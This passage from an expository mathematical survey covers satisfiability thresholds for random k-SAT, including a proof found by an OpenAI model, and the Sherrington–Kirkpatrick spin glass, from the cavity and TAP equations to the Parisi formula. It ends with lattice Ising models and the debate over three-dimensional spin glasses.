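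The proof assumes in many places that k is large, and nobody has worked out k₀. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, note that even the easier half, which shows that no solutions exist above the predicted density, needs k ≥ 3269 as written. The half about clusters needs a still larger k. All the experiments with SP used far shorter clauses.

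### Narrowing the window

For smaller k, even the existence of a threshold remained open until 2026. Gaia Carenini approached the problem through the width of the transition, which is the number of random clauses needed to reduce the share of satisfiable formulas from, say, 90% to 10%. Friedgut's theorem, published with an appendix by Jean Bourgain, implies that the width is at most of order n/log log n. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown that a width of order n/(log n)^(1+δ), for any δ > 0, would imply that the location of the transition converges.

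*The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, August 2026) proves a bound of order n/log n, which just misses this criterion. The argument sets K = n/W, where W is the width of the transition in clauses. If W is large, the probability of a contradiction rises slowly as clauses are added. A theorem of Keevash, Lifshitz, Long and Minzer then gives a set of about K clauses that raises this probability by at least e^(−cK), for some constant c. Carenini shows that the set can be chosen so that it is not contradictory by itself, and that e^(c′K) random clauses, for another constant c′, have a comparable effect. But in a model where each possible clause appears independently, the number of clauses fluctuates by about √n, so adding D more random clauses can change the probability by at most about D/√n. These two bounds are compatible only if K is at least of order log n, which means that W is at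 most of order n/log n.

Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*, recounts that a second report by Carenini reduced the width to order n^(1/2 + 1/k). For k = 3 this is n^(5/6), well within what Abbe and Montanari's criterion requires. Carenini therefore proved that a threshold exists for every k ≥ 3.

### The proof by OpenAI's model

An OpenAI model found another proof, which does not need the criterion. OpenAI released it in October 2026 among hundreds of preprints on 372 open problems. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) rewrites it for human readers. The proof adds random clauses one at a time and studies the breaking point H, the largest number of clauses for which the formula still has a solution.

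Let f be the number of the n variables that are frozen, in the strict sense that they take the same value in every solution. A new clause removes all the solutions only if its k variables are all frozen and all have the wrong sign, which has probability (f/2n)ᵏ. If a tenth of the variables in a 3-SAT formula are frozen, this probability is 1 in 8,000. The formula then typically stays satisfiable for at most about 8,000 more clauses, a tiny number if n is a billion. Formulas with many frozen variables must therefore be rare.

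Suppose we delete a variable x from every clause that contains it, leaving those clauses with k − 1 variables. If the resulting formula has a solution, x can take either value, so x can be frozen only if the shortened clauses cause a contradiction. A shortened clause is more likely to cause one than a full clause, but Gamarnik shows that, up to a small error, about 2n^(1/k) full clauses together are at least as likely to cause one as a single shortened clause. The probability that x is frozen is therefore at most the drop in the probability of satisfiability when a few times n^(1/k) clauses are added, again up to a small error. These drops sum to at most order n^(1/k) over all possible numbers of clauses, because the probability can only fall from 1 to 0 once. So f, averaged over the number of clauses, is also at most of order n^(1/k).

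The bound does not cover variables that are frozen only within a cluster, such as the core bits in random linear equations.

The bound on f limits how much H varies. The Efron-Stein-Steele inequality bounds the variance of H by the sum, over all clauses, of the average squared change in H when that clause is left out. A clause can eliminate all the solutions only if it involves frozen variables, and the bound on f makes each average at most of order n^(2/k). There are order n clauses, so the variance is at most of order n^(1+2/k), and H typically stays within about n^(1/2 + 1/k) of its average. This is small compared with n for k ≥ 3, but for k = 2 it would be of order n and the argument would give no useful bound.

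### Splitting a formula in two

It remains to show that the breaking point per variable converges as n grows. The proof compares a formula on n variables with two separate formulas on n₁ and n₂ variables, where n₁ + n₂ = n. It uses combinatorial interpolation, which Bayati, Gamarnik and Tetali had developed for problems of this kind. This method replaces the clauses of the large formula one at a time. The variables in each new clause all come from the first formula's n₁ variables with probability n₁/n, and otherwise all come from the second formula's n₂ variables.

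Suppose that f₁ variables in the first group and f₂ in the second are frozen just before a new clause arrives. An ordinary clause and a restricted one then remove all the solutions with these probabilities:

$$\Big(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2n}\Big)^k\;\le\;\frac{n_1}{n}\Big(\frac{f_1}{2n_1}\Big)^k+\frac{n_2}{n}\Big(\frac{f_2}{2n_2}\Big)^k$$

The inequality holds because xᵏ is a convex function. For example, let k = 3, let the groups be equal in size, and suppose that a fifth of the variables in the first group are frozen and none in the second. An ordinary clause removes all the solutions with probability 1/8,000, and a restricted one with probability 1/2,000. So each replacement can only make satisfiability less likely. If the two small formulas each have a solution with probability 1/2, the large one has a solution with probability at least 1/4. (The exact statement lets the numbers of clauses vary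 randomly.)

Since H is rarely far from its average, a density at which a quarter of formulas are satisfiable must be close to λₙ, the density at which half are. Gamarnik shows that joining two large formulas can lower this density only slightly. If the formulas have n₁ and n₂ variables, and n = n₁ + n₂, then λₙ is at least the smaller of the corresponding densities for n₁ and n₂ variables, minus 5/n^δ, where δ = (k − 2)/(4k).

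We can build a large formula from smaller ones by repeatedly joining pairs of roughly equal size. Each join introduces a small error, but the errors shrink geometrically as the formulas grow, so their total is small if the starting formulas are large. The halfway density can therefore never fall much below a value it has already reached at large n. Since it is also bounded, it must converge. Friedgut's theorem for k-SAT is then a corollary.

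Adding up the errors over repeated doublings of n also shows why Carenini's first bound was not enough. If the relative error at size n is 1/log n, the error after j doublings is proportional to 1/j, and the sum of these errors is infinite. If the relative error is 1/(log n)^(1+δ) with δ > 0, the sum is finite.

None of these results gives the value of the threshold, and the proofs by Carenini and by OpenAI's model would be equally valid if the 3-SAT threshold were 4.1. For k = 3, the bound on the accumulated errors guarantees only that, when n is at least r², λₙ is no lower than λᵣ minus about 420/r^(1/12). For r = 375, the largest size that Lundow and Markström tested, the subtracted term is about 257. It falls below 0.005, the size of the error they suspect in the cavity prediction, only when r is greater than 10⁵⁹.

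### Upper bounds for 3-SAT

A different kind of interpolation gives a numerical upper bound on the threshold. It uses the cavity expression for the complexity Σ, which measures the number of clusters. This expression depends on the distribution of w, the fraction of clusters in which a variable is frozen against a clause. The cavity method requires this distribution to solve the SP equations, but for 3-SAT one can use any distribution, and if the expression is then negative at some clause density, a large random formula at that density almost surely has no solution.

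Vorobyev's proof replaces the clauses with simpler constraints. In a clause such as (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), it replaces the last two variables with independent coin tosses that come up false with probabilities w₂ and w₃. If both do, x₁ has to satisfy the constraint alone, and otherwise there is no constraint. Once every clause has been replaced, each variable can be set separately, so a lower bound on the number of violated constraints is easy to calculate. The effect of the replacements depends on expressions of the form

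$$B^3-3BC^2+2C^3=(B-C)^2(B+2C)\ge 0$$

where B comes from the literals that are false in every best setting of the partly replaced formula, and C comes from the coins. Nobody knows B, but the expression is never negative, so the error always has the same sign. This is how a formula that physicists derived by assuming independence gives a rigorous bound without that assumption. A poor choice of distribution gives a weaker bound but never a false one.

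Silvio Franz and Michele Leone, following Francesco Guerra's work on spin glasses, were the first to adapt interpolation to such sparse systems. Ding, Sly and Sun used it to prove the upper bound in their theorem. Vorobyev's calculation uses only three values of w: 0.05 and 0.85 with probability 1/4 each, and 0.4 with probability 1/2. At density 4.268 the result is below −0.00001. Vorobyev checked the arithmetic exactly and formalized the whole proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The upper bound had previously fallen from 5.191 to 4.506 and then to 4.4898.

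In November Achlioptas and Vorobyev used the distribution that SP produces. They started with every w equal to 1/2, applied the SP equations repeatedly, and proved that the distribution converges at every density between 4.20 and 4.28. The complexity falls steadily through this range and reaches zero between 4.2667842934 and 4.2667842941, so the 3-SAT threshold is less than 4.2667842941. They also proved the corresponding bound for every k ≥ 3, so the threshold is never above the one-step prediction.

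Their calculation also rules out one of Lundow and Markström's two explanations for why 4.267 might be too high, namely that physicists had solved the equations inaccurately. If the 3-SAT threshold is 4.262 or less, then the one-step assumption must be wrong. For k = 4, the equations give 9.9324, slightly above the 9.931 that Mertens and colleagues had calculated from random populations of surveys.

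Lower bounds are much weaker. The best that Vorobyev lists is 3.52, from proofs that certain algorithms usually find a solution below that density. Two teams obtained it independently, and one, Hajiaghayi and Sorkin, left the rigorous justification of its numerical calculations to later work. SP with decimation solves large formulas up to a density of about 4.2, but nobody has proved that it will do so in general.

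### Does one level of clusters suffice?

In *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, Panchenko (2026) identifies the threshold exactly for every k ≥ 3. The formula in the title is the full version of the cavity method, which allows any number of levels of clusters within clusters. It gives the smallest possible number of violated clauses, divided by n. One again inserts a trial distribution, now with any number of levels, and any trial that gives a negative value shows that every setting violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Panchenko had already proved the difficult converse, that the best trials give the exact answer, for formulas in which violated clauses are penalized but allowed. From this, Panchenko deduces that the threshold is the largest density at which no trial gives a negative value.

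The full cavity method thus gives the correct 3-SAT threshold. Its one-step version uses only some of the possible trials, so it can overestimate the threshold but not underestimate it. Panchenko leaves open whether the two versions agree for every k ≥ 3. Stability tests by Mertens and colleagues suggest they do, while simulations by Lundow and Markström suggest they may not for k = 3.

The theorem also implies that if the threshold is below 4.2667, some trial gives a negative value at a density below 4.2667. Finding such a trial would disprove the prediction, and the calculation might be as short as Vorobyev's. Confirming the prediction requires proving that no such trial exists, or proving in some other way that solutions exist at densities up to 4.2667.

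Panchenko's paper also answers one of the open questions that Gamarnik lists, whether the best setting could violate only a vanishing fraction of the clauses just above the threshold. If so, the minimum number of violations per variable would still be zero there, and the full cavity formula could not locate the threshold. OpenAI's model had ruled this out for 3-SAT, and Panchenko extends its argument to every k ≥ 3. If the best setting violates only a vanishing fraction of clauses, deleting relatively few variables makes the formula satisfiable. Such deletions can only slightly raise the density at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable, so at any lower density the original formula almost surely has a solution.

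Gamarnik also expects the existence proof to extend to other constraint problems, such as graph colouring. Zakharov has extended it to a version of k-SAT in which the literals of a clause must not all be equal, and to colouring points with two colours so that no listed group of k points has only one colour. In both problems, flipping every variable turns one solution into another, so no variable is frozen in the strict sense. Zakharov instead groups variables whose values relative to each other are the same in every solution. Whether a threshold exists for colouring ordinary graphs with a given number of colours remains open in general.

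Other problems lack the convexity that the argument needs. Gamarnik gives the example of dividing the nodes of a sparse random graph into two halves with as few edges as possible between them. The average minimum number of edges is at most proportional to n, but nobody has proved that this average divided by n converges.

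## The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model consists of N spins, s₁, …, s_N, each equal to +1 or −1. Every pair of spins interacts, and the total energy is

$$E=-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j$$

where the couplings J are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. These preferences conflict: if J₁₂ and J₂₃ are positive and J₁₃ is negative, any choice of the three spins goes against at least one of them. At inverse temperature β (1 divided by the temperature), a configuration has probability proportional to e^(−βE), so large β favours low energies.

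David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published the model in 1975 and calculated that the lowest energy per spin is about −0.798 for large N. The correct value is −0.763. The same calculation gave a negative entropy, which is impossible for spins with two values, so they could tell that something was wrong. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *50 years of spin glass theory*, recall that Sherrington designed the model to be exactly solvable so that he could test the assumptions in a theory of spin glasses, which are magnetic alloys whose atomic magnets freeze in irregular directions.

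Any three spins form a triangle, so the graph is full of short loops, including about N³/6 of length three. These loops have little effect because each coupling is about 1/√N in size. The product of the three couplings around a triangle is about N^(−3/2), with a random sign, and the sum of these products is typically about 0.4 however large N is. Together, the loops of k spins contribute about βᵏ/√(2k) to log Z, which is negligible compared with N and shrinks as k grows, provided β is below 1. The SK model is also a limit of sparse models. Zamponi (2010) notes in *Mean field theory of spin glasses* that a spin glass on a random graph has the same log Z per spin as the SK model once each spin has very many neighbours.

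### The field on a removed spin

The field on spin i is the sum of Jᵢⱼsⱼ over the other spins. If those spins are held fixed, the average of sᵢ is tanh(β × field). The naive mean-field equation replaces each sⱼ by its average, mⱼ:

$$m_i=\tanh\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}m_j\Big)$$

The majority-opinion equation m = tanh(βm) is the case where every coupling is 1/N. With random couplings the equation is wrong, because mⱼ already includes the influence of spin i. Spin i adds Jᵢⱼmᵢ to the field on j, which changes mⱼ by about β(1 − mⱼ²)Jᵢⱼmᵢ. This change acts back on i through the same coupling, so the field on i includes an echo of its own average:

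$$\beta m_i\sum_j J_{ij}^2(1-m_j^2)\approx\beta(1-q)\,m_i$$

where q is the average of mⱼ². The squared couplings are all positive, so N terms of size 1/N add up instead of cancelling. In the opinion model the squares are only 1/N², and the echo vanishes for large N, as *Against temperature chaos in naive Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations* points out.

The cavity method avoids the echo by removing spin i first. The other spins then know nothing of the couplings Jᵢⱼ, and if they are nearly independent of each other, the field they produce at the empty site is Gaussian with some mean h̄ and variance 1 − q. Putting spin i back with value s multiplies the weight of each configuration by e^(βs × field), which averages to e^(βsh̄ + β²(1−q)/2). The second part of the exponent is the same for s = 1 and s = −1, so mᵢ = tanh(βh̄). To write this using the averages in the complete system, we subtract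 the echo:

$$m_i=\tanh\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}m_j-\beta^2(1-q)\,m_i\Big)$$

This is the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equation, published in 1977, and the subtracted part is called the Onsager reaction term.

The correction changes the temperature at which the spins begin to freeze. When all the averages are small, the naive equation reduces to m = βJm, where J is now the matrix of couplings. The largest eigenvalue of J is 2, so nonzero solutions appear at β = 1/2. The TAP equation reduces to (1 + β²)m = βJm, so nonzero solutions appear when 1 + β² = 2β, which gives the correct value, β = 1.

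### Approximate message passing

Belief propagation on this system needs two messages for every pair of spins, or about 10⁸ for 10,000 spins. But the message from spin j to spin i differs from mⱼ only by the small influence of i. *New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) expands the messages in powers of 1/√N and recovers the TAP equation, which has one unknown per spin.

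To solve the equation by iteration, one must know which round's averages belong in the reaction term. The influence of spin i reaches its neighbours in one round and returns in the next, so the echo comes from two rounds earlier:

$$m_i^{k+1}=\tanh\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}m_j^{k}+h-\beta^2(1-q_k)\,m_i^{k-1}\Big)$$

Here h is an external field that acts equally on every spin, and q_k is the average squared value in round k. Erwin Bolthausen introduced this iteration. Approximate message passing (AMP) generalizes it by allowing other functions in place of tanh.

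*On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations* (Chen and Tang, 2020) compares AMP with an iteration that applies the cavity step literally. When this second iteration calculates a spin's value, it leaves out all the spins that will later use that value. This keeps the couplings independent of the values they multiply, but requires a separate calculation for every path that never repeats a spin. Chen and Tang prove that after any fixed number of rounds, the mean squared difference between the two iterations is at most a constant divided by N.

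It follows that the fields in AMP are Gaussian across the spins, and a single number describes each round:

$$q_{k+1}=E\big[\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt{q_k}\,z+h)\big]$$

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. In random 2-SAT the cavity method had to follow a whole distribution of messages. Here one number is enough, because each field is the sum of many small contributions.

### A negative entropy

The fixed point of this recursion also gives the partition function Z. By the calculation above, adding a spin multiplies Z by 2 cosh(βh̄) e^(β²(1−q)/2), where h̄ is Gaussian with variance q if there is no external field. The couplings among the old spins must also become slightly weaker, because their variance should now be 1/(N + 1). This lowers log Z by β²(1 − q²)/4, and plays the same role as removing surplus clauses in 2-SAT. The result is the replica symmetric formula:

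$$\frac{\log Z}{N}\to\log 2+E\big[\log\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big]+\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2$$

Up to β = 1 the only solution is q = 0, and the formula correctly gives log 2 + β²/4. At low temperature, 1 − q is approximately √(2/π)/β, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\log Z}{N}\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\beta-\frac{1}{2\pi}=0.798\,\beta-0.159$$

When β is very large, only the configurations with the lowest energy matter, so log Z is −β times that energy plus the entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of such configurations. The formula therefore gives a lowest energy of −0.798 per spin and an entropy of −0.159 per spin. For 100 spins, that would mean about 10⁻⁷ configurations of lowest energy, but there must be at least one.

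Simulations that Kirkpatrick and Sherrington published in 1978 also gave a value different from −0.798. This was weaker evidence, because a computer search may miss the lowest energy.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had used the replica method, which starts from

$$E[\log Z]=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\log E[Z^n]$$

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings. Averaging over the couplings leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps between replicas. The overlap of two configurations is the average of sᵢsᵢ′ over all spins. For large N, one n × n table of overlaps dominates this expression. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q, wrote the answer as a formula in n, and set n to 0.

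As Zecchina and Perrupato explain, this takes several steps without proof. It extends a result for whole numbers to n = 0, takes N to infinity before n goes to 0 instead of afterwards, and guesses the form of the table. Also, when n is between 0 and 1, the number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, is negative, and the best q then minimises the expression instead of maximising it. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) calls it an open problem to give such formulas a mathematical meaning.

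*Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023) reports that physicists first suspected the order of the limits as the source of the negative entropy. But the cavity calculation doesn't involve n and gives the same negative entropy. The mistake must therefore lie in the assumption, common to both methods, that spins are nearly independent and so all pairs of configurations have the same overlap.

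### Testing for instability

Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless found a more sensitive test in 1978. In cavity terms, suppose the fields on all the spins change by small random amounts. A change in the field on spin j changes mⱼ by β(1 − mⱼ²) times as much, and the couplings pass this on to every other spin. The average effect is zero because the couplings have random signs, but each step multiplies the mean squared change by

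$$\beta^2E\big[(1-m^2)^2\big]=\beta^2E\big[\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\big]$$

If this factor is greater than 1, small disturbances grow, and distant influences cannot be ignored.

With no external field, the factor exceeds 1 at every β above 1. At β = 2 the factor is about 1.4 and the replica symmetric formula is already wrong, but the entropy it gives is about 0.15 per spin, which is a possible value. The entropy becomes negative, and therefore impossible, only at lower temperatures.

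A strong enough external field brings the factor back below 1, across a boundary called the de Almeida–Thouless line. Fabio Toninelli proved that the replica symmetric formula fails wherever the factor is greater than 1. The converse remained open until Lopatto (2026) proved, in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, that the formula is correct wherever the factor is at most 1 and the field is positive, which makes the test exact for the SK model.

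The stability test is not exact in general. Lopatto cites counterexamples among models whose interactions involve more than two spins, where the replica symmetric solution passes the corresponding test and is still wrong. This can happen because a test based on small changes cannot detect a very different solution. In random linear equations, for example, BP's messages of 1/2 are stable against small disturbances at every density, yet the estimated number of solutions is wrong above a density of 0.918.

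### Clusters within clusters

In 1979 Giorgio Parisi dropped the assumption that all replicas have the same overlap. He first divided them into groups, with one overlap within groups and a smaller one between them. This is called one-step replica symmetry breaking. It works for random linear equations, but for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model it only brings the zero-temperature entropy closer to zero, as *Free Energy from Replica Wormholes* (2020) recounts. Parisi then divided each group into smaller groups, and so on. With two levels of division the lowest energy is −0.7636, according to *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025).

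The entropy per spin at zero temperature is −χ²/4 for any number of levels of replica symmetry breaking, where χ is the limit of β(1 − q) and q is the overlap within the smallest groups. In the replica symmetric solution, χ = 0.798, so the entropy is −0.159. *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Attractor Neural Network Models* explains that χ vanishes only with infinitely many levels. *New technique for replica symmetry breaking with application to the SK-model* (2008) carried the calculation to 200 levels, where the energy was within about 10⁻¹¹ of its limit. The entropy shrinks toward zero roughly as the number of levels to the power −10/3.

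In the limit, a function q(x) replaces the single number q. Parisi explained in 1983 that x is the probability that two configurations drawn at random have an overlap of at most q(x), if we disregard an overall flip of all the spins. The replica symmetric theory makes q(x) constant. In Parisi's theory, overlaps vary, and the configurations form a family tree. For any three of them, the two smallest overlaps are equal, just as two siblings are equally distant from a cousin. Physicists call this ultrametricity.

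The cavity calculation now works up the tree. Let u(s, x) be the contribution of one added spin to log Z, apart from a constant, when the field is known down to the level of the tree with overlap s. Here x is β times the field. At the finest level, u(1, x) = log cosh x. Suppose that a fraction m of pairs have overlaps of at most s, and that none have overlaps between s and a larger value s′. Then

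$$u(s,x)=\frac1m\log E\Big[\exp\big(m\,u(s',\,x+\beta\sqrt{s'-s}\;z)\big)\Big]$$

For m = 1 this averages the partition function, and as m approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary average of u, the logarithm. Values in between are needed because adding a spin changes the weights of the clusters, and those whose field on the new spin is strong gain weight relative to the others. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) gives the version for infinitely many levels, in which the steps become a differential equation.

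The Parisi formula is

$$\frac{\log Z}{N}\to\min_\mu\Big[\log2+u(0,0)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1 s\,\mu([0,s])\,ds\Big]$$

where μ is a trial distribution of overlaps and μ([0, s]) is the fraction of overlaps up to s. If μ puts all its weight on a single value q, the expression in brackets is exactly the replica symmetric formula. Dividing the minimum by β and letting β go to infinity gives the lowest energy, −0.763168.

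The table also includes a cruder estimate, analogous to the estimate of 5.19 for 3-SAT. The average number of configurations with energy near −eN is about 2ᴺe^(−e²N), which falls to 1 at e = √(ln 2).

| Estimate | Lowest energy per spin | Entropy per spin at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of configurations falls to 1 | −0.833 | 0 |
| Replica symmetric | −0.798 | −0.159 |
| Two levels of groups | −0.7636 | slightly negative |
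| Infinitely many levels | −0.7632 | 0 |

The same constant appears in the graph-splitting problem for which Gamarnik's convexity argument fails. Montanari describes a theorem for random graphs whose average number of neighbours per node, d, grows with the number of nodes. The smallest number of edges between two equal halves is then about d/4 − 0.763√(d/4) per node. For d = 100, a random split cuts 25 edges per node and the best split cuts about 21.2.

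### Proving the Parisi formula

Francesco Guerra and Toninelli proved in 2002 that log Z/N converges as N grows. Guerra then proved that the expression in brackets is an upper bound on the limit for every trial distribution μ. He used interpolation, the technique that later gave upper bounds for k-SAT. His bound implies that −0.798, though wrong as an estimate, is a valid lower bound on the energy. The bound also explains why Parisi's formula takes a minimum.

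Guerra's bound has an explicit error term that is never negative. In 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that for the best μ this term vanishes in the limit, which established the Parisi formula. Neither Guerra's proof nor Talagrand's uses replicas or assumes that configurations form a tree.

Dmitry Panchenko later proved the tree structure itself, which the cavity method had taken from Parisi's replica calculation. He started from the Ghirlanda–Guerra identities, equations that restrict how the overlaps of a newly drawn configuration can depend on those already drawn. The identities hold in the SK model after a change to the energy too small to affect log Z/N. Panchenko showed that any overlaps that satisfy them must be ultrametric.

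These results left open which μ is best and whether it needs infinitely many levels. Auffinger, Chen and Zeng proved in *The SK model is infinite step replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature* (2017) that it does at zero temperature. Zhou proved in *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) that just below the critical temperature the overlaps fill an entire interval. In July 2026 Lopatto extended this to every β above 1 with no external field. The overlaps have a smooth density from 0 up to a largest value, and a positive fraction of pairs have exactly that largest overlap.

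The proof rules out gaps between the overlaps that occur. Let Γ(s) be the mean square of a spin's average when the field is known down to level s. For the best μ, Γ(s) must equal s at every overlap that occurs, and its slope there must be at most 1. If no overlaps occurred between a and b, Γ would have to rise from a to b with an average slope of 1. But Lopatto shows that inside such a gap the slope can only fall and then rise. The slope would then be greatest at a or b, where it is at most 1, so its average would be less than 1, a contradiction.

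If there are no gaps, the slope is exactly 1 throughout. At the largest overlap, the slope is the factor that de Almeida and Thouless calculated, but evaluated with the correct distribution of fields. Parisi's solution is therefore on the edge of instability at every temperature below the critical one.

*FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026) proves that at zero temperature the hierarchy covers every overlap from 0 up to 1. ChatGPT 5.6 constructed the proof. The paper also shows that the largest overlap is below 1 by between 1/β² and 2/β², compared with 0.798/β in the replica symmetric theory. Hence χ is at most 2/β and vanishes at zero temperature, which is necessary for the entropy to be zero. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (Lopatto, October 2026) proves that the overlaps also fill an interval when there is an external field and replica symmetry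 fails. The lowest overlap is then positive, and a positive fraction of the pairs have exactly the lowest overlap, as do a positive fraction for the highest.

### Finding a configuration of low energy

The Parisi formula gives the lowest energy but not a configuration that has it. A simple way to find a low-energy configuration is to take the signs of the entries of J's leading eigenvector, which gives an energy per spin of −2/π, or about −0.637. Semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation, does no better.

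In 2019 Montanari found an AMP algorithm that comes within any chosen fraction ε of the lowest energy, in time proportional to N² for fixed ε. It follows one branch of the tree from the root to a leaf. It starts near the zero vector and takes many small steps, each at right angles to the current position, until it is close to a vector of +1s and −1s. The solution of Parisi's equation determines how far each spin moves in response to its field. The reaction terms subtract the feedback from all earlier steps, so the fields remain Gaussian and their variances can be calculated in advance. Researchers have no comparable description of survey propagation with decimation, which changes the formula it is working on as it makes choices.

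The algorithm's guarantee assumes that the overlaps have no gaps. With a gap, the tree would have a stretch without branches, and small steps could not follow it to the lowest energy. Physicists had long believed that the SK model has no gaps, but nobody had proved it when Montanari published the algorithm. Chen points out that Lopatto's theorem proves the assumption for every β above 1, so the guarantee is now unconditional. Montanari reports that in models with a gap, AMP algorithms of this type stop short of the optimum, and so does a broader class of algorithms whose output changes predictably when the couplings change.

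Proving that a particular set of couplings has no configuration of much lower energy is a different problem. The largest eigenvalue of J gives a lower bound of about −1 per spin on the energy. According to Montanari, a sequence of convex methods that need much more computation gives no improvement, even when their running time is exponential in a small power of N. There is also evidence that no efficient method can do better. Researchers have constructed random couplings that have a hidden configuration of energy close to −1 per spin, but that a broad class of algorithms cannot distinguish from ordinary SK couplings. The Parisi value would be wrong for those couplings, and no known efficient test would reveal the error.

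## Lattices and permanents, where short loops spoil the estimate

The SK model is full of short loops, but each coupling is so weak that the loops hardly matter. In a crystal, each atom interacts strongly with a few neighbours, and these neighbours also influence each other through other atoms nearby. So they stay correlated when the atom is removed, however large the crystal is.

### The Ising magnet

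The simplest model of such a crystal is the Ising model on a square lattice. Each spin is +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours contributes −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they disagree. Below a critical temperature, most of the spins agree. Lars Onsager solved the model exactly in 1944 and found a critical temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269.

Naive mean-field theory replaces each of a spin's four neighbours by the average m, which gives m = tanh(4m/T), with nonzero solutions below T = 4. BP does better because it removes a spin before estimating its neighbours. If a weak field acts on distant spins, each step inwards multiplies its influence by tanh(1/T). Three messages combine at every spin, so the influence dies out when 3 tanh(1/T) is less than 1. The Bethe estimate of the critical temperature is therefore 2/ln 2, or about 2.885. In d dimensions each spin has 2d neighbours,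 so 2d − 1 replaces 3, and the mean-field estimate is 2d.

| Dimension | Mean field | Bethe | True value | Error of the Bethe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2.885 | 2.269 | 27% |
| 3 | 6 | 4.933 | 4.512 | 9% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.952 | 6.680 | 4% |

The true values for three and four dimensions come from numerical work, since nobody has solved those cases exactly. Between the estimated and true critical temperatures, BP gives a nonzero average spin, although the true average is 0. On the square lattice at T = 2.5, for example, it converges to 0.74 or −0.74, depending on where it starts.

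The neighbours to the right of a spin and above it share another neighbour at the corner. If we remove the spin from the centre of a 3 × 3 block at the true critical temperature, these two neighbours still have a correlation of about 0.18, and the rest of the lattice increases it. BP takes this correlation to be zero.

Counting paths explains why the estimate is too high and why it improves with dimension. BP lets influence spread along every path that doesn't immediately turn back, which gives three choices per step on the square lattice. But many of these paths return to spins they have already visited. Michael Fisher proved in 1967 that it is enough to count paths that never visit a spin twice, and their number grows by a factor of 2.638 per step. Using 2.638 instead of 3 gives 2.507, a rigorous upper bound on the critical temperature, which is still too high because paths that cross each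 other do not carry separate influences. In higher dimensions a path has more directions available and is less likely to run into itself, so the growth factor is closer to BP's, at 4.684 instead of 5 in three dimensions and 6.774 instead of 7 in four.

The Bethe estimate also gets the shape of the transition wrong. It predicts that the average spin vanishes as the square root of the distance to the critical temperature. The correct exponent is 1/8 in two dimensions, about 0.33 in three, and 1/2 only above four. In exactly four dimensions, the square root has a logarithmic correction.

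### The three-dimensional spin glass

Some real spin glasses are alloys, such as copper with a few manganese atoms scattered through it (Tahriri, Mahdikhah and colleagues, *Spin Glasses*, 2025). In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed a lattice model for spin glasses, the Ising model with a random coupling between each pair of neighbouring spins.

If the couplings are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate depends on the mean squared influence of a distant field, as in the SK model. In three dimensions this grows when 5 tanh²(1/T) exceeds 1, which puts the freezing temperature at 2.08, but simulations find about 1.10. In two dimensions the estimate is 1.52, but simulations find no freezing at any temperature above zero. Short loops therefore make the estimate much less accurate here than in the ordinary magnet.

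Physicists still disagree about what happens below the freezing temperature. Some think Parisi's hierarchy of clusters, now proved for the SK model, also describes three dimensions. Others favour the droplet theory, developed by Daniel Fisher and David Huse in the 1980s, in which there are only two states, each obtained from the other by flipping every spin. All other low-energy configurations come from flipping compact regions called droplets, and the energy needed to flip a droplet typically grows with its size.

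*On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (2026) describes the dispute in terms of two quantities. The first is the overlap between two configurations. The second is the dimension of the interfaces that separate regions where the overlap differs. An interface in a cube of side L crosses a number of links proportional to L raised to this dimension, so it fills space if the dimension is 3. There are four possible combinations, and each has its supporters:

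| | Interfaces fill space | Interfaces are thinner |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlaps vary** | Replica symmetry breaking | "Trivial–nontrivial" picture |
| **One overlap, apart from its sign** | Chaotic pairs | Droplets |

In the chaotic-pairs picture, a sample of any given size has only two states, but which two changes erratically as the sample grows.

Simulations can measure how often two configurations have an overlap near zero. Replica symmetry breaking predicts that this frequency stays constant as the sample's width L grows, while the droplet theory predicts that it falls roughly as L^(−0.2). In simulations of samples up to about 32 spins across, the frequency has stayed nearly constant, which favours replica symmetry breaking. Supporters of the droplet theory reply that these samples are too small, since even their theory predicts a fall of only 24% when L quadruples. In 2012 Burcu Yucesoy,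 Helmut Katzgraber and Jonathan Machta looked at individual samples instead of averages. They found that the share of samples with a sharp peak near zero overlap grew with size in the SK model but not in three dimensions. Parisi and others answered that the same data were compatible with replica symmetry breaking.

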